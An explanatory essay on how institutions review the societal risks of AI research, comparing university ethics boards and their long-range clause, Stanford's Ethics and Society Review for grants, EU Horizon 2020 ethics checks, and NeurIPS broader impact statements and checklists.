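# Stanford's Ethics and Society Review compared with NeurIPS broader impact statements and similar mechanisms

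## What university ethics boards leave out, and proposals to widen them

In research ethics review, people outside a project judge whether the work is acceptable. In the United States, this review grew up around medical experiments, and its main purpose is still to protect participants. But much research in artificial intelligence (AI) has no participants. A team can build a system from existing data and publish it, and any harm comes later, when a police force or a hospital uses the system. The field calls this kind of harm, to a society or to groups within it, "societal risk". Universities, companies, conferences and journals have tried several ways of making AI researchers think about it.

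These mechanisms act at different stages of a project. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) acts at the grant stage, when a faculty panel examines a project's societal risks before funding is released. An institutional review board (IRB), the ethics committee of a US university or hospital, must approve a study before researchers start collecting data from people. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS asked authors to submit a broader impact statement with their papers in 2020, and since 2021 it has asked them to complete a checklist instead. Some conferences and journals send papers that raise ethical concerns to an ethics reviewer during the publication process, or publish an ethics statement with the article.

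*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared such mechanisms by timing and scope. IRBs review research early, but they consider only the effects of the research process itself. The NeurIPS statement also covered later applications, but it was written after the research was finished. Funding bodies such as the US National Science Foundation ask about a broad range of impacts early on, though their wording mostly invites applicants to describe benefits. None of the mechanisms compared was early, broad and as concerned with harms as with benefits. One obvious remedy is to widen the scope of the boards that already review research early.

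### How a board works

The US Public Health Service began requiring review committees at the institutions it funded in 1966. In a memorandum that the National Academies quote, the Surgeon General listed among the concerns of social research "the protection of the subject from misuse of the findings". Concern that findings can hurt people is therefore old, although the memorandum covered only harm to research subjects.

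Congress put the boards into law with the National Research Act of 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men in Alabama untreated for syphilis. The act also created a National Commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles that still underlie US research ethics. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires researchers to limit harm and increase benefit, and justice requires a fair spread of burdens and benefits. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) turned the commission's advice on boards into regulations in 1981. According to the National Academies, 15 federal departments and agencies published a shared version, the Common Rule, in 1991. *Ethics choices during the Human Genome Project reflected their policy world* (2025) puts the current number of signatories at 20.

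Under the HHS rule (1981), a board has at least five members from more than one profession. One must have mainly nonscientific concerns, and one must have no other tie to the institution. A majority of the board meets to discuss a proposal and can approve it, demand changes or refuse it, but one experienced member can approve a low-risk study alone. The board reviews each study again at least once a year and can suspend one that goes wrong. To approve a study, it must find, among other things, that subjects will give informed consent and that their risks are reasonable in relation to the benefits to them and the importance of the knowledge the study should yield.

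### The long-range clause

Under the same provision, now 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), a board weighing risk "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". The regulation gives effects on public policy as its example.

The clause comes from the National Commission's report on IRBs, which appeared in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1978). The commission wanted boards to count only the risks and benefits of conducting the research. It added that an institution might still consider long-range consequences when deciding whether it wanted such research on its premises, and that the board could advise the institution's leaders in such cases. HHS adopted the exclusion but left out the sentence about advice. A few commentators had called the clause unclear and wanted it deleted, while a few others supported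 it. HHS responded by restating the limit more plainly but gave no reasons for it.

It is harder to establish why the commission wanted the limit. *Big Health Data Research and Group Harm* (Doerr and Meeder, 2022) suggests that researchers feared worries about the public good would prevent vital studies. Its main evidence is a later recollection by Albert Jonsen, a member of the commission, that strengthening the principle of justice risked making the good of the community the justification for research again. This evidence is thin because, as Doerr and Meeder acknowledge, Jonsen was speaking about justice and not about the clause. The fear he described also seems to have been that society's benefit would override the subject, not that vital studies would be lost. Either fear would be a reason to exclude effects on society altogether, but the rule counts the importance of the knowledge in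 a study's favour while ignoring harm from applying it.

### A face-recognition model

A team that downloads a million captioned photographs from public web pages and trains a model to put names to faces may have no human subjects under the commission's definition. The definition covers anyone about whom a researcher obtains data through intervention or interaction, or obtains identifiable private information. The team does not interact with the people in the photographs. The photographs identify them, but information counts as private only where a person could reasonably expect that nobody was recording or that the material would stay out of public view.

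Even if the board disagrees, perhaps because friends had posted many of the pictures, the project probably still escapes review. In 1981 HHS exempted research on existing data from publicly available sources, and the current Common Rule keeps a similar exemption.

If the team invites forty volunteers to a laboratory to test the model, the study involves human subjects, so the institutional review board (IRB) will ask about their consent and the storage of their images. But the board may not treat it as a risk that a government could use the model to track down dissidents. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that removing bias from the system would not prevent that use. They report that many IRBs decline to review AI research without direct human involvement, and that Stanford's board does not class a study of an algorithm as human-subjects research.

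Another gap is that the Common Rule requires IRB review only for federally funded research. Vayena and colleagues, in *Towards a New Ethical and Regulatory Framework for Big Data Research*, cite the Facebook–Cornell study that caused an outcry in 2014. Researchers varied the emotional content that Facebook users saw, without telling them, to see how their mood and behaviour changed. The study would almost certainly have needed IRB approval if it had been federally funded. Many institutions apply the Common Rule to all their research anyway, and Maryland and New York require it.

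The limits of review may also affect which risks researchers notice. In Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, the bioethicist David Magnus, one of the ESR's founders, describes a project on wearable robots. The team had handled the risks to participants very well but had given no thought to the privacy problems such devices were likely to cause outside the laboratory.

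### Proposals for a wider remit

One proposal is to redefine "human subject". According to Data & Society's *Human-Subjects Protections and Big Data*, the old definition once worked well enough because technical safeguards kept people's data at a distance from their everyday lives. That distance has shrunk. Doerr and Meeder cite a method that uses Facebook posts to identify a person in a database of daily step counts. A broader definition would bring the face-recognition project before a board, but the long-range clause would still limit what the board could consider. Bernstein and colleagues found that the broader definition had not been widely adopted.

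Doerr and Meeder emphasise harm to groups. Their example is a health-care algorithm that used the past cost of care to estimate how sick patients were. Because Black patients had had unequal access to care, the algorithm underestimated their needs. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Removing names from the data does not prevent such harm, because the group characteristics remain and the people harmed may never have been in the dataset. *Historical Perspectives on Ethical and Regulatory Aspects of Human Participants Research* (2020) finds some support for counting such harm in the Belmont Report, which recognises that research can hurt members of a group who did not take part in it.

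It is difficult to identify which group a study might harm. Bioethics Today's *Looking Beyond the IRB* warns that researchers may use a familiar social category as a stand-in for the people actually at risk, and raises this as an objection to addressing group harm through informed consent. Another weakness is that a participant cannot consent for everyone else in the group.

Other proposals target the long-range clause itself. Doerr and Meeder think it limits boards unnecessarily. They want a survey of IRBs, followed by a public discussion that could lead to new guidance or a revised rule, but they don't demand repeal. They also report that some professionals already treat the clause as absolute, while others hold that "should not" is weaker than "cannot" and allow some discussion of long-range effects. A reader commenting on Hurley's blog post *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*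 suggests a cleverer reading, that boards may consider downstream effects when they judge the importance of the knowledge. This would correct the imbalance in what boards weigh without changing the law, but it comes close to bringing back considerations that HHS had excluded.

Officials have discussed the matter without settling it. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees IRBs within HHS, included the oversight of big-data research outside the Common Rule in its 2019 workshop. It held another workshop in September 2021 on risks to third parties, and the advisory committee SACHRP met the following month. According to Doerr and Meeder, participants at both 2021 meetings repeatedly raised the clause and the question of who, if anyone, should review long-range effects. *The Need for IRB Leadership to Address the New Ethical Challenges* (2024) urged boards to take on the societal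 impact of portable brain scanners that rely on AI.

A separate body is the remaining option. Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2020), in *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, doubt whether IRBs should oversee big-data research at all. *Are we expecting too much from existing research ethics committees?* (2025) gives a reason to be cautious about giving them more work: the same small committees often review everything from drug trials to ethnographies and student projects, using rules meant for biomedical experiments.

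Microsoft Research has run a review programme with a wider remit since 2013. Bernstein and colleagues, who drew on it in designing the ESR, say that it uses an anthropological approach to examine effects on communities and societies as well as on individuals. They call this breadth "unfortunately rare". Far more projects need review under this approach, presumably including the face-recognition model even without its forty volunteers. Bioethics Today warns that new bodies may communicate badly with the old ones and apply rules unevenly.

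### Objections and replies

Ethics boards may not be able to judge a study's effects on society. Before the 1981 rule, many commentators told HHS that IRBs lacked the expertise to judge even a study's scientific methods, and the final rule dropped the requirement that they do so, leaving methods to peer review. Predicting effects on society is harder. *Beyond Research Ethics* (2019) adds that some consequences may be unknown to anyone at the time of review. The usual reply is that boards can bring in outside experts, which the rules allow. Elizabeth Buchanan, a research ethicist interviewed for *IRBs Face Unique Ethics Questions About Big Data Research*, notes that boards have long done this, but she thinks big data raises too many legal, ethical and technical questions at once for it to be an easy solution.

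Prunkl and colleagues describe a UK funding competition that offers a little evidence that specialists help. Nanoscience applicants had to list the possible environmental, health and societal effects of their work. None addressed future societal impacts, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had lacked guidance. The few who went further had involved people from other disciplines. But more thoughtful applicants may also have been more likely to seek such colleagues, so the example is only suggestive.

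Delay is a serious objection to widening review because US policy once deliberately narrowed it. In 1981, HHS exempted whole categories of low-risk research so that boards could concentrate on dangerous studies. Critics still complain of bureaucracy, inefficiency and large differences between boards' decisions, although surveys suggest that most people involved regard IRBs as useful and necessary. A fast track for harmless AI projects would reduce the boards' workload, but someone would still have to decide which projects are harmless, and that decision is most of the work of reviewing societal risk.

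The argument from academic freedom is also old. When HHS proposed in 1979 to require review even of research it did not fund, some commentators called this an intrusion on academic freedom, and some called it unconstitutional prior restraint. HHS dropped that extension, partly because its lawyers found no clear mandate for it. It kept review of social research that posed risks to subjects, having seen no evidence that review had unduly hampered such work. That reply applies only partly to wider review. A board that protects participants from injury is easier to defend than one that judges how a finding might affect public policy, where its members' politics could easily decide the matter. Doerr and Meeder answer that wider review need not mean more refusals. They expect long-range effects to justify stopping a study only rarely, and they want safeguards against paternalism.

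Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that boards encourage compliance instead of thought. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) recalls committees whose members seemed more worried about apostrophes than about ethics. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* (2016) describes a study in which Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88 per cent of cases, while half of the reviews contained no comparison of risks and benefits. If boards often skip this comparison for research participants, asking them to consider society as well may only lengthen the form. Dawson and colleagues would keep advance review, which at least gives researchers a reason to prepare, and add a discussion after the project of the harms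 and benefits that occurred.

### What has changed

The long-range clause remained in the federal rule through both the adoption of the Common Rule in 1991 and the revision that took effect in January 2019. None of the proposals to drop or narrow it has become law.

There is little evidence on boards that consider effects on society anyway. For *How IRBs View and Make Decisions about Social Risks*, Klitzman contacted the leaders of 60 IRBs and interviewed leaders from 34, along with 12 members and administrators. Despite the clause, they differed in whether and how they weighed social risks, and in how much weight they gave them relative to risks to individuals. The interviews cannot show whether considering social risks prevents any harm, and Bioethics Today points out that strong evidence is missing even that IRBs protect participants.

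A university can set up a wider review without a new federal rule. Under the 1981 regulations, an institution may turn down research that its IRB has approved, and the National Commission had thought long-range effects might be relevant to that decision.

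## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: no grant money before the review

Stanford set up a review of this kind in 2020. Bernstein, a computer scientist, told Stanford University that the idea came from an email about a rejected grant application, in which the philosopher Debra Satz pointed out that IRBs don't consider risks to society. Bernstein and Satz joined Magnus and the political scientist Margaret Levi in proposing a plan to the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards research grants to the university's faculty. HAI agreed to make the review a condition of its grants.

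The founders chose grants because a university has little other leverage over AI researchers. Researchers often need funding, and they apply for it early, when they can still change their data, their methods or the people they consult. A condition on a grant also applies to everyone who wants the grant, including people who would never volunteer to talk with an ethicist.

### From application to payment

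Applicants submit an ESR statement, usually about a page long, with their proposal. They first describe the risks to the society they are studying or designing for, to groups within it that may be especially vulnerable, and to the rest of the world. They then name a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how they will apply it in their own project. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a health-care algorithm that may be biased against Black patients. The team might propose that developers should audit all such algorithms for under-represented groups, and then explain how it will collect the data for its own audit. The founders added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

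HAI first judges the scientific merit of the proposals and forwards only those it would like to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel read each proposal. One knows the broad field, and the other comes from elsewhere in the university. The panel has included anthropologists, historians and philosophers as well as engineers. Each reader scores the project from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned") and writes comments for the researchers, who never see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the projects with the highest scores and decides which teams must reply.

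Every team receives the panel's comments without the panelists' names, and for most teams the process ends there. The rest enter what the founders call iteration. They answer the panel's concerns in writing, the panelists read the answer, and the chairs write back or arrange a meeting. The chairs handle this correspondence themselves, partly so that panelists don't have to quarrel with a colleague. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* says the panel's feedback takes one to two weeks.

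The ESR then recommends for or against funding, but HAI makes the final decision. According to the instructions for applicants, *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, HAI's executive leadership also settles any case where the panel and a team cannot agree. The panel can therefore delay a grant and advise against it, but cannot veto it.

### A stress sensor for the workplace

One of the first seed grants (small grants for early-stage ideas) went to a team from medicine and electrical engineering that wanted to measure stress at work with a noninvasive device. In their ESR statement, the researchers recognised that repressive governments and oppressive employers might use such a device for surveillance. In response, they wrote only that they would take privacy and the user's agency seriously, without offering a principle or design decision.

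The panelists asked which specific features would address the risk. One of them also pointed the team to earlier work in which researchers had committed to telling participants their own stress levels. After meeting with one of the chairs, the team wrote a reply about how it would protect the data. This still didn't answer the panelists' question, because securing a laboratory database doesn't restrict an employer who buys the finished product. The researchers eventually promised to explain the privacy-preserving parts of their design, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. The panel judged that this promise, together with the conversations, was enough for the level of risk.

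That seems a modest result for several rounds of discussion. The promise may influence other engineers, but it would not stop an employer. Bernstein and colleagues report a firmer outcome for one of the large grants, for an AI tutor. The panel asked whether schools would use the tutor to replace teachers and whose data would train it. It also warned that if the system learned to maximise long-term engagement, it might concentrate on the pupils it was most likely to keep and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer. The researchers agreed to design the system assuming a teacher is in the room, to test it with diverse groups, and to work with experts on educational equity throughout. An outsider could check at least the first two commitments.

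A third team proposed models for analysing satellite and similar images for environmental purposes. It argued that authoritarian states would gain little from the models because they already had the resources to build their own. The second part of the statement was meant to discourage this kind of argument. The panelists noted that it relied on an assumption about what malicious users would prefer, but they let the project proceed without requiring a reply.

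### The first year

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It required iteration on all six large grants and ten of the 35 seed grants, and three of those seed grants went through more than one round. It eventually supported every project.

Bernstein and colleagues examined the researchers' statements and the panelists' comments for the 35 seed grants. On 26 of them, panelists raised at least one issue that the researchers had not mentioned. Researchers most often wrote about unrepresentative data or participants, in 18 statements. Panelists most often raised harm to particular groups, for 11 projects, while only seven teams had raised it themselves. These results are better evidence than an opinion survey that a second reader adds something. However, panelists asked to find problems will usually find some, and a new issue may not be important.

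The team surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects, and 23 replied. All the respondents were willing to go through the ESR again, and 58 per cent said that it had influenced the design of their project. The journal version, *Ethics and society review*, gives the same figures, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 87 to 100 per cent for willingness and 37 to 77 per cent for influence. The share of projects influenced could therefore be anywhere from just over a third to just over three-quarters. Among researchers who had not had to iterate, 37 per cent would take part again only if a funder required it. All those who had iterated would do so voluntarily, which is surprising because they had done the most work.

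The interviews were less encouraging. Of 16 grantees, four named a concrete change they had made, and one of these had changed the project's main research question. Six more were too early in their projects to name a change but expected one. Five saw no effect. The last said that the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected, so even a review at the grant stage can come too late.

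Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021) describes a project that did change. Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, led a team planning buildings that sense how their occupants feel and adapt to them. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff, which the team had not thought through. The team began to consider new ways of aggregating and anonymising the data, and expanded its research into how people want others to use their information. Billington also took up the panel's suggestion to speak publicly in favour of privacy-preserving research.

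This evidence has serious limits. The researchers reported on their own behaviour, and nobody had measured it beforehand, so Bernstein and colleagues cannot say what the researchers would have done without the review. A few had applied to HAI partly because of the ESR and were presumably well disposed towards it. The survey left out the six large grants, which had all gone through iteration. People outside the ESR and HAI faculty conducted the interviews, which helps, but the scheme's designers wrote the evaluation. A fairer test would compare similar projects with and without the review, for example by introducing it for half of a funder's applicants a year before the other half.

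### Criticisms and replies

A panel that supports every proposal may seem willing to approve anything. The founders say they want to improve projects rather than filter them, and that advising against a grant is a last resort. Levi told Stanford HAI that the decisions "are ultimately up to the individual researcher". But Bernstein and colleagues concede that being too lenient would turn the process into ethics-washing, and at least one panelist wanted to veto several projects. Researchers seem ready for a stricter panel. Of the 16 interviewed, 11 agreed to some degree that it should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, though five of them wanted a real attempt at iteration first. Others, mostly engineers, were wary. One feared that a project's social value would become part of its score, and another thought that a worrying technology needs more research because someone will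 build it anyway.

The lack of refusals matters less, I think it fair to say on the founders' own account, than whether teams keep their promises.

The founders planned to review each project again through its annual grant report, but they have published no results from any such checks. A medical researcher said in the interviews that an IRB gets into trouble if it approves harmful experiments, while the ESR would face no comparable consequences. To the researcher, this made it unclear how much authority the ESR should have.

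Panelists also tend to behave like referees. Bernstein and colleagues call this an open challenge, because they want panelists to coach researchers. By their count, panelists raised new risks on 26 seed projects but suggested specific ways of reducing a risk on only six, and proposed a possible collaborator on two. One engineer who had iterated found the last round "a little bit like busy work" and could not see how the ESR differed from an IRB. A better exchange concerned a study of sea levels. The panelists asked how the team would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. They dropped the question after accepting the researcher's explanation that living close to an ice sheet does not make a community's sea level change more. The founders have suggested replacing some of the written reviews with short conversations, which might produce more exchanges like this one but would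 take more faculty time.

Nobody on the panel represents the communities that the research may affect. The founders call this an obvious limitation and have so far responded by seeking a wide range of disciplines. But a sociology professor who may know a good deal about poor families still cannot speak for them. CASBS's *How to develop new institutional arrangements to help researchers* summarises a discussion organised by the founders' own research centre at Stanford. Participants wanted researchers to involve communities at the very start, while the design can still change.

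Researchers complained most consistently that the prompt was vague. One engineer said it amounted to asking "what do you think is wrong?" Many applicants also filled their statements with IRB matters, such as participant safety, which appeared in 14 of the 35. The founders have dealt with this complaint more fully than with the others. The revised instructions include a table of common risks, each with an example principle and commitment, and exclude anything an IRB would review. One example commitment is to keep a sensor's data on the user's device, which addresses the surveillance problem better than the stress-sensor team's answer did. Clearer instructions may not help everyone, since Bernstein and colleagues noticed that many of the researchers who asked for more material had not spent time on the existing material.

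The objection about academic freedom is harder to answer. The founders reply that researchers can take a rejected project to another funder. This is convincing while only one institute at one university runs such a review, but it would be less convincing if many funders copied it, as the founders hope they will. Political disagreement could then become a real obstacle. A reader commenting on Hurley's post recalls a meeting where it became clear that some IRB staff would regard research supporting the value of gun control as harmful.

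### Growth since 2021

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed over 160 proposals from more than 250 researchers, involving over $67 million in research funds, according to a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) from Stanford HAI (2024) and the ESR's leaders. The $67 million probably includes money that HAI had promised or applicants had requested, because Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* reports that the institute has distributed only $50 million in total since 2018.

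Bias was the most common risk and came up in 80 per cent of HAI projects. Deliberate misuse followed at 61 per cent and worsening inequality at 60 per cent. Loss of privacy came up in 45 per cent, and the exclusion of affected communities in 26 per cent. The panel also excludes affected communities. Concern about misuse seems to have grown. In the first year, ten seed-grant statements and eight panel responses mentioned it, so it came up in at most 18 of 35 projects. The comparison is rough because the ESR team has since changed its categories.

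The letter also describes a team that went further than the panel required. The team was developing software to predict whether new chemicals are toxic, and the examples in the prompt helped them realise that someone could use it to design poisons. The researchers promised to publicise the tool's proper uses and monitor how people used it, and the panelists encouraged them to do more. The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and returned to the ESR of their own accord. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

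HAI has kept the requirement, and the calls for its *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* and *2026 Seed Grants* both provide for an ethics and society review alongside the scientific one. Expansion has been slower than the founders hoped. Magnus told Stanford University that the biggest challenge was getting from 35 or 40 proposals to 400 or 4,000, but 160 proposals in about four and a half years is still roughly 35 a year. Bernstein and colleagues thought that staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals professors had to read by sorting them first. The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper, reports that the ESR occasionally receives requests to review projects outside the grant process, that its staff have begun to expand it beyond HAI, and that students in a design course have gone through a mock version. There is little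 sign that other universities have adopted the model, and it still seems to lack an independent evaluation.

### Other funders

In 2024 NSF asked the public how researchers deal with ethical, social, safety and security concerns, and how its grants might encourage them to do so (Social Science Space, *NSF Seeks Input on Research Ethics*, 2024). The ESR's leaders replied that NSF should expand its broader impacts statement, which every applicant already writes, to cover harms as well as benefits. They also suggested adding one or two reviewers with the right expertise to existing panels, which would take less time than setting up a separate process. With these changes, far more researchers than Stanford can reach would have to write about harms, but without iteration they might write the same reassuring paragraphs as the ESR's first applicants.

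NSF does not appear to have taken up the proposal. It has since archived the call for its Ethical and Responsible Research programme, which had helped fund the ESR, though this does not prove that the programme has ended. Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Impact on the NSF Portfolio*, the outline of a student research project, places the programme in a portfolio that federal disinvestment since January 2025 may have affected.

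The European Union has applied ethics review to grants on a much larger scale. Under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, applicants completed a checklist of ethics issues. Proposals in line for funding went through an ethics check, usually by two or more outside experts. Serious or complex problems led to a deeper assessment. The experts could clear the project, clear it on conditions or, very rarely, reject it. The checklist covered misuse and military applications, but much of it concerned how research was conducted, such as work with human participants, animals and personal data.

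Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020 grant proposals*, studied 8,482 projects in line for funding under two of the programme's main schemes. Experts attached conditions to 4,936 of them, or 58 per cent. In those projects, applicants identified about 8,000 ethics issues and experts about 18,300. The gap was widest in the physical sciences and engineering, where experts found more than three times as many issues as applicants. These figures exaggerate how much applicants miss in general, because the researchers left out the projects that experts cleared without conditions. Still, the pattern is similar to the one in the Stanford counts, which covered only 35 projects.

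The European funders let researchers meet many of the ethics conditions after signing the grant agreement. This applied to more than 99 per cent of the conditions in the fellowship and training schemes that Buljan and colleagues examined, and to 26 per cent for European Research Council grants. A funder that signs first loses some of the pressure that Stanford relies on, but it can monitor the project for longer. Experts required an independent ethics adviser for 9 per cent of the projects, which is more follow-up than the ESR has reported. Under its *Framework for research ethics*, Britain's Economic and Social Research Council also considers suspending payments or ending a grant if an ethics committee demands changes so large that the project no longer qualifies for its support.

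## The NeurIPS impact statement of 2020 and the checklist that replaced it

Conferences, like funders, can make researchers think about societal risk, because researchers need to publish as well as raise money. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 full submissions in 2020, so a rule there reaches far more projects than Stanford's panel does, but only after the research is finished.

### The 2018 proposal

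Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues argued for such a rule in *It's Time to Do Something* (2021), first published as a blog post in 2018. They complained that computer scientists advertise the benefits of their research and leave out the harms, like doctors who describe what a treatment cures but ignore its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that authors discuss all reasonable impacts, good and bad, and support their claims, usually with citations. As a first test of what is reasonable, authors would have to address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage.

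One of their examples is crowdwork, in which many people do small paid tasks online. Someone who invents a new crowdwork system would have to discuss the very low pay that such systems encourage. The inventor might design the system to work at higher wages too, or argue for extending minimum-wage law to these workers.

In their proposal, Hecht and colleagues would still allow a paper to be published even if its authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good. But they thought that someone who kept choosing antisocial projects should find it harder to get a job or a promotion, as a plagiarist does.

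They expected authors to object that nobody can foresee how people will use a technology. They answered that authors already predict benefits under the same uncertainty, and that some harms, such as job losses from self-driving vehicles, were obvious years ahead. They also expected some authors to paste in standard wording, but thought even that would improve on papers that almost never mentioned harm.

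### The 2020 rule

Two years later, NeurIPS required all authors to include a broader impact statement covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society, positive and negative. The statement didn't count towards the eight-page limit. NeurIPS (2020) said in its answers to authors' questions that those with very theoretical or general work could write that the discussion was not applicable, and it supplied the sentence "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence". It gave other authors a few sentence openings to complete, along with links to Hecht and colleagues' paper, two unofficial guides and one example.

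The organisers were less clear about the consequences of a bad statement. They told authors that nobody would reject a paper solely because of its statement, but that reviewers would check whether the statement was adequate. In the call for papers, however, they warned that they might reject a submission on ethical grounds. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Littman, one of the organisers, explained that reviewers would judge only technical merit and that specialists would assess papers flagged for ethical concerns.

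Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, call this a conflict that invited confusion. The rules are technically compatible, since a conference can accept a paper despite a poor statement and still reject harmful research. The incentive they created was a bigger problem. Nanayakkara and colleagues think the statements plausibly influenced which papers reviewers flagged. If so, describing a serious misuse in detail was riskier than writing two bland sentences.

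### What authors wrote

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The average statement was 169 words long. Around 10 per cent of papers opted out, for example by stating that the requirement was not applicable. The opt-out rate was 25 per cent in theory and 24 per cent in optimisation, but only 2 per cent in applications and 1 per cent in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Three-quarters of the theory papers contained some kind of statement, even though NeurIPS had said they could skip it.

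The 10 per cent figure probably understates how many statements were empty. Ashurst and colleagues read only the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer to decide which were opt-outs. They counted every longer statement as a real attempt, though a longer statement can easily avoid the question too.

They also found that authors tended to emphasise the positive. On average, a statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 1.3 synonyms of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation". These counts are a crude measure, because an author who denies any negative consequences still uses a negative word, and the sentence openings that NeurIPS suggested contained both "positive" and "negative".

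*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had the longest statement, at 4,337 words, about 25 times the average. The statement discussed deliberate misuse, bias and energy use, and reported tests of how the model wrote about gender, race and religion. The format clearly allowed serious work by a large team with a system that people might soon use, but few others took the opportunity. Excluding the GPT-3 paper, statements in language processing averaged 223 words. Those in computer vision averaged 166, slightly below the overall mean, although that field produces the tools for face recognition and surveillance.

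Length is a poor measure of quality, so Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and sorted their contents into themes. They stopped at 300 because further statements added little new. Authors wrote about subjects such as privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, and about technical matters such as accuracy and robustness. They didn't always explain how a technical improvement would affect anyone. One statement only named psychophysics and crowdsourcing as the main fields of application. A better one explained how the method could affect parole decisions. In a poster on the same study, *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research*, the team suggested giving authors guidance on connecting a technical contribution to its consequences for society.

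*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 researchers, about three-quarters of whom had submitted to NeurIPS that year. Most of those who had submitted spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84 per cent wrote it without help from outside the team. More than three-quarters believed reviewers had ignored it. Asked what would have helped, 92 per cent chose examples. One respondent wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others valued the exercise because it made researchers reflect. Abuhamad and Rheault recruited through mailing lists and social media, so the percentages may not hold for NeurIPS authors in general, but less than two hours seems plausible for a paragraph of 169 words.

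### The checklist of 2021

The 2021 programme chairs replaced the compulsory statement with a paper checklist. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) gave two main reasons, drawn partly from a survey of authors. Authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs also hoped authors would think about these matters earlier, so they built the checklist into the paper template.

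Most of the checklist's questions are about good scientific practice, such as whether the authors described the limits of their work or shared their code. On societal risk, the chairs asked, "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could answer yes, no or not applicable, and could add a short justification. Answering "no" was not grounds for rejection, and the chairs promised to tell reviewers to reward candour about harm.

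The discussion itself now counted towards the page limit, wherever authors put it. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra space for societal impacts first, but didn't reserve it for that purpose. Authors now had to weigh a paragraph on misuse against another experiment, and most would probably expect the experiment to do more for their chances of acceptance.

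### Fewer discussions after the change

Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of societal impact in 768 (32.9 per cent) of the papers from 2021. In 2020, 90 per cent of accepted papers had included at least an attempt at one.

The two teams measured different things. Every accepted paper in 2020 had a section on broader impact, so Ashurst and colleagues only had to decide which authors had opted out. In 2021 the discussion could be anywhere, so Liu and colleagues searched papers and their appendices for five phrases, including "societal impact" and "negative impact", and counted papers with none of them as having no discussion. To check the method, they read 12 of the 1,566 papers without a match and found no discussion in any of the 12.

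Twelve papers is a small sample. If the search had missed a discussion in one of every five papers, a sample of 12 would still contain no misses about 7 per cent of the time. But even that error rate would raise the 2021 share to only about 46 per cent, so the drop is too large for the difference in method to explain. When NeurIPS stopped requiring a statement, most authors stopped writing one, although the checklist still included a question about harm.

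The figures can't show that authors thought less about harm, because some may have considered the question, decided it didn't apply and not mentioned it in the paper. A voluntary rule might even have improved the remaining discussions, since authors with nothing to say no longer had to write one.

The 231 discussions that Liu and colleagues read closely show little sign of such an improvement. Authors discussed benefits in 36 per cent of them, although NeurIPS had asked only about harms. They mentioned malicious users in 14 per cent. They proposed a mitigation in 26 (11 per cent) and carried one out in five (2.2 per cent). In one of those five, authors worried about the environmental impact of training large models provided an approximation that needed much less computing. More often, authors asked practitioners to take care, left the matter to future research, or pointed out that every method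 of the same kind had the same faults.

Liu and colleagues fear that writing such statements may strengthen researchers' belief that the consequences are not their responsibility. That is possible, but for some of these researchers the belief may be correct. Someone who improves a general method for grouping data can do little about how a police force uses it, and a promise to do so would not mean much. The low rate of mitigation is more worrying for applied work, where authors have more control. NeurIPS authors could name a risk without saying what they would do about it, whereas Stanford's panel can keep asking a team for its plan before the team receives its funding.

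### The wording in 2026

NeurIPS has since tightened the checklist. In question 10 of 16 in its template for this year's papers, NeurIPS (2026) asks whether authors discuss "both potential positive societal impacts and negative societal impacts" of their work. Authors must justify every answer in one or two sentences, including "no" and "not applicable". The conference rejects papers that lack a checklist without reviewing them, and it publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper, which was optional in 2021.

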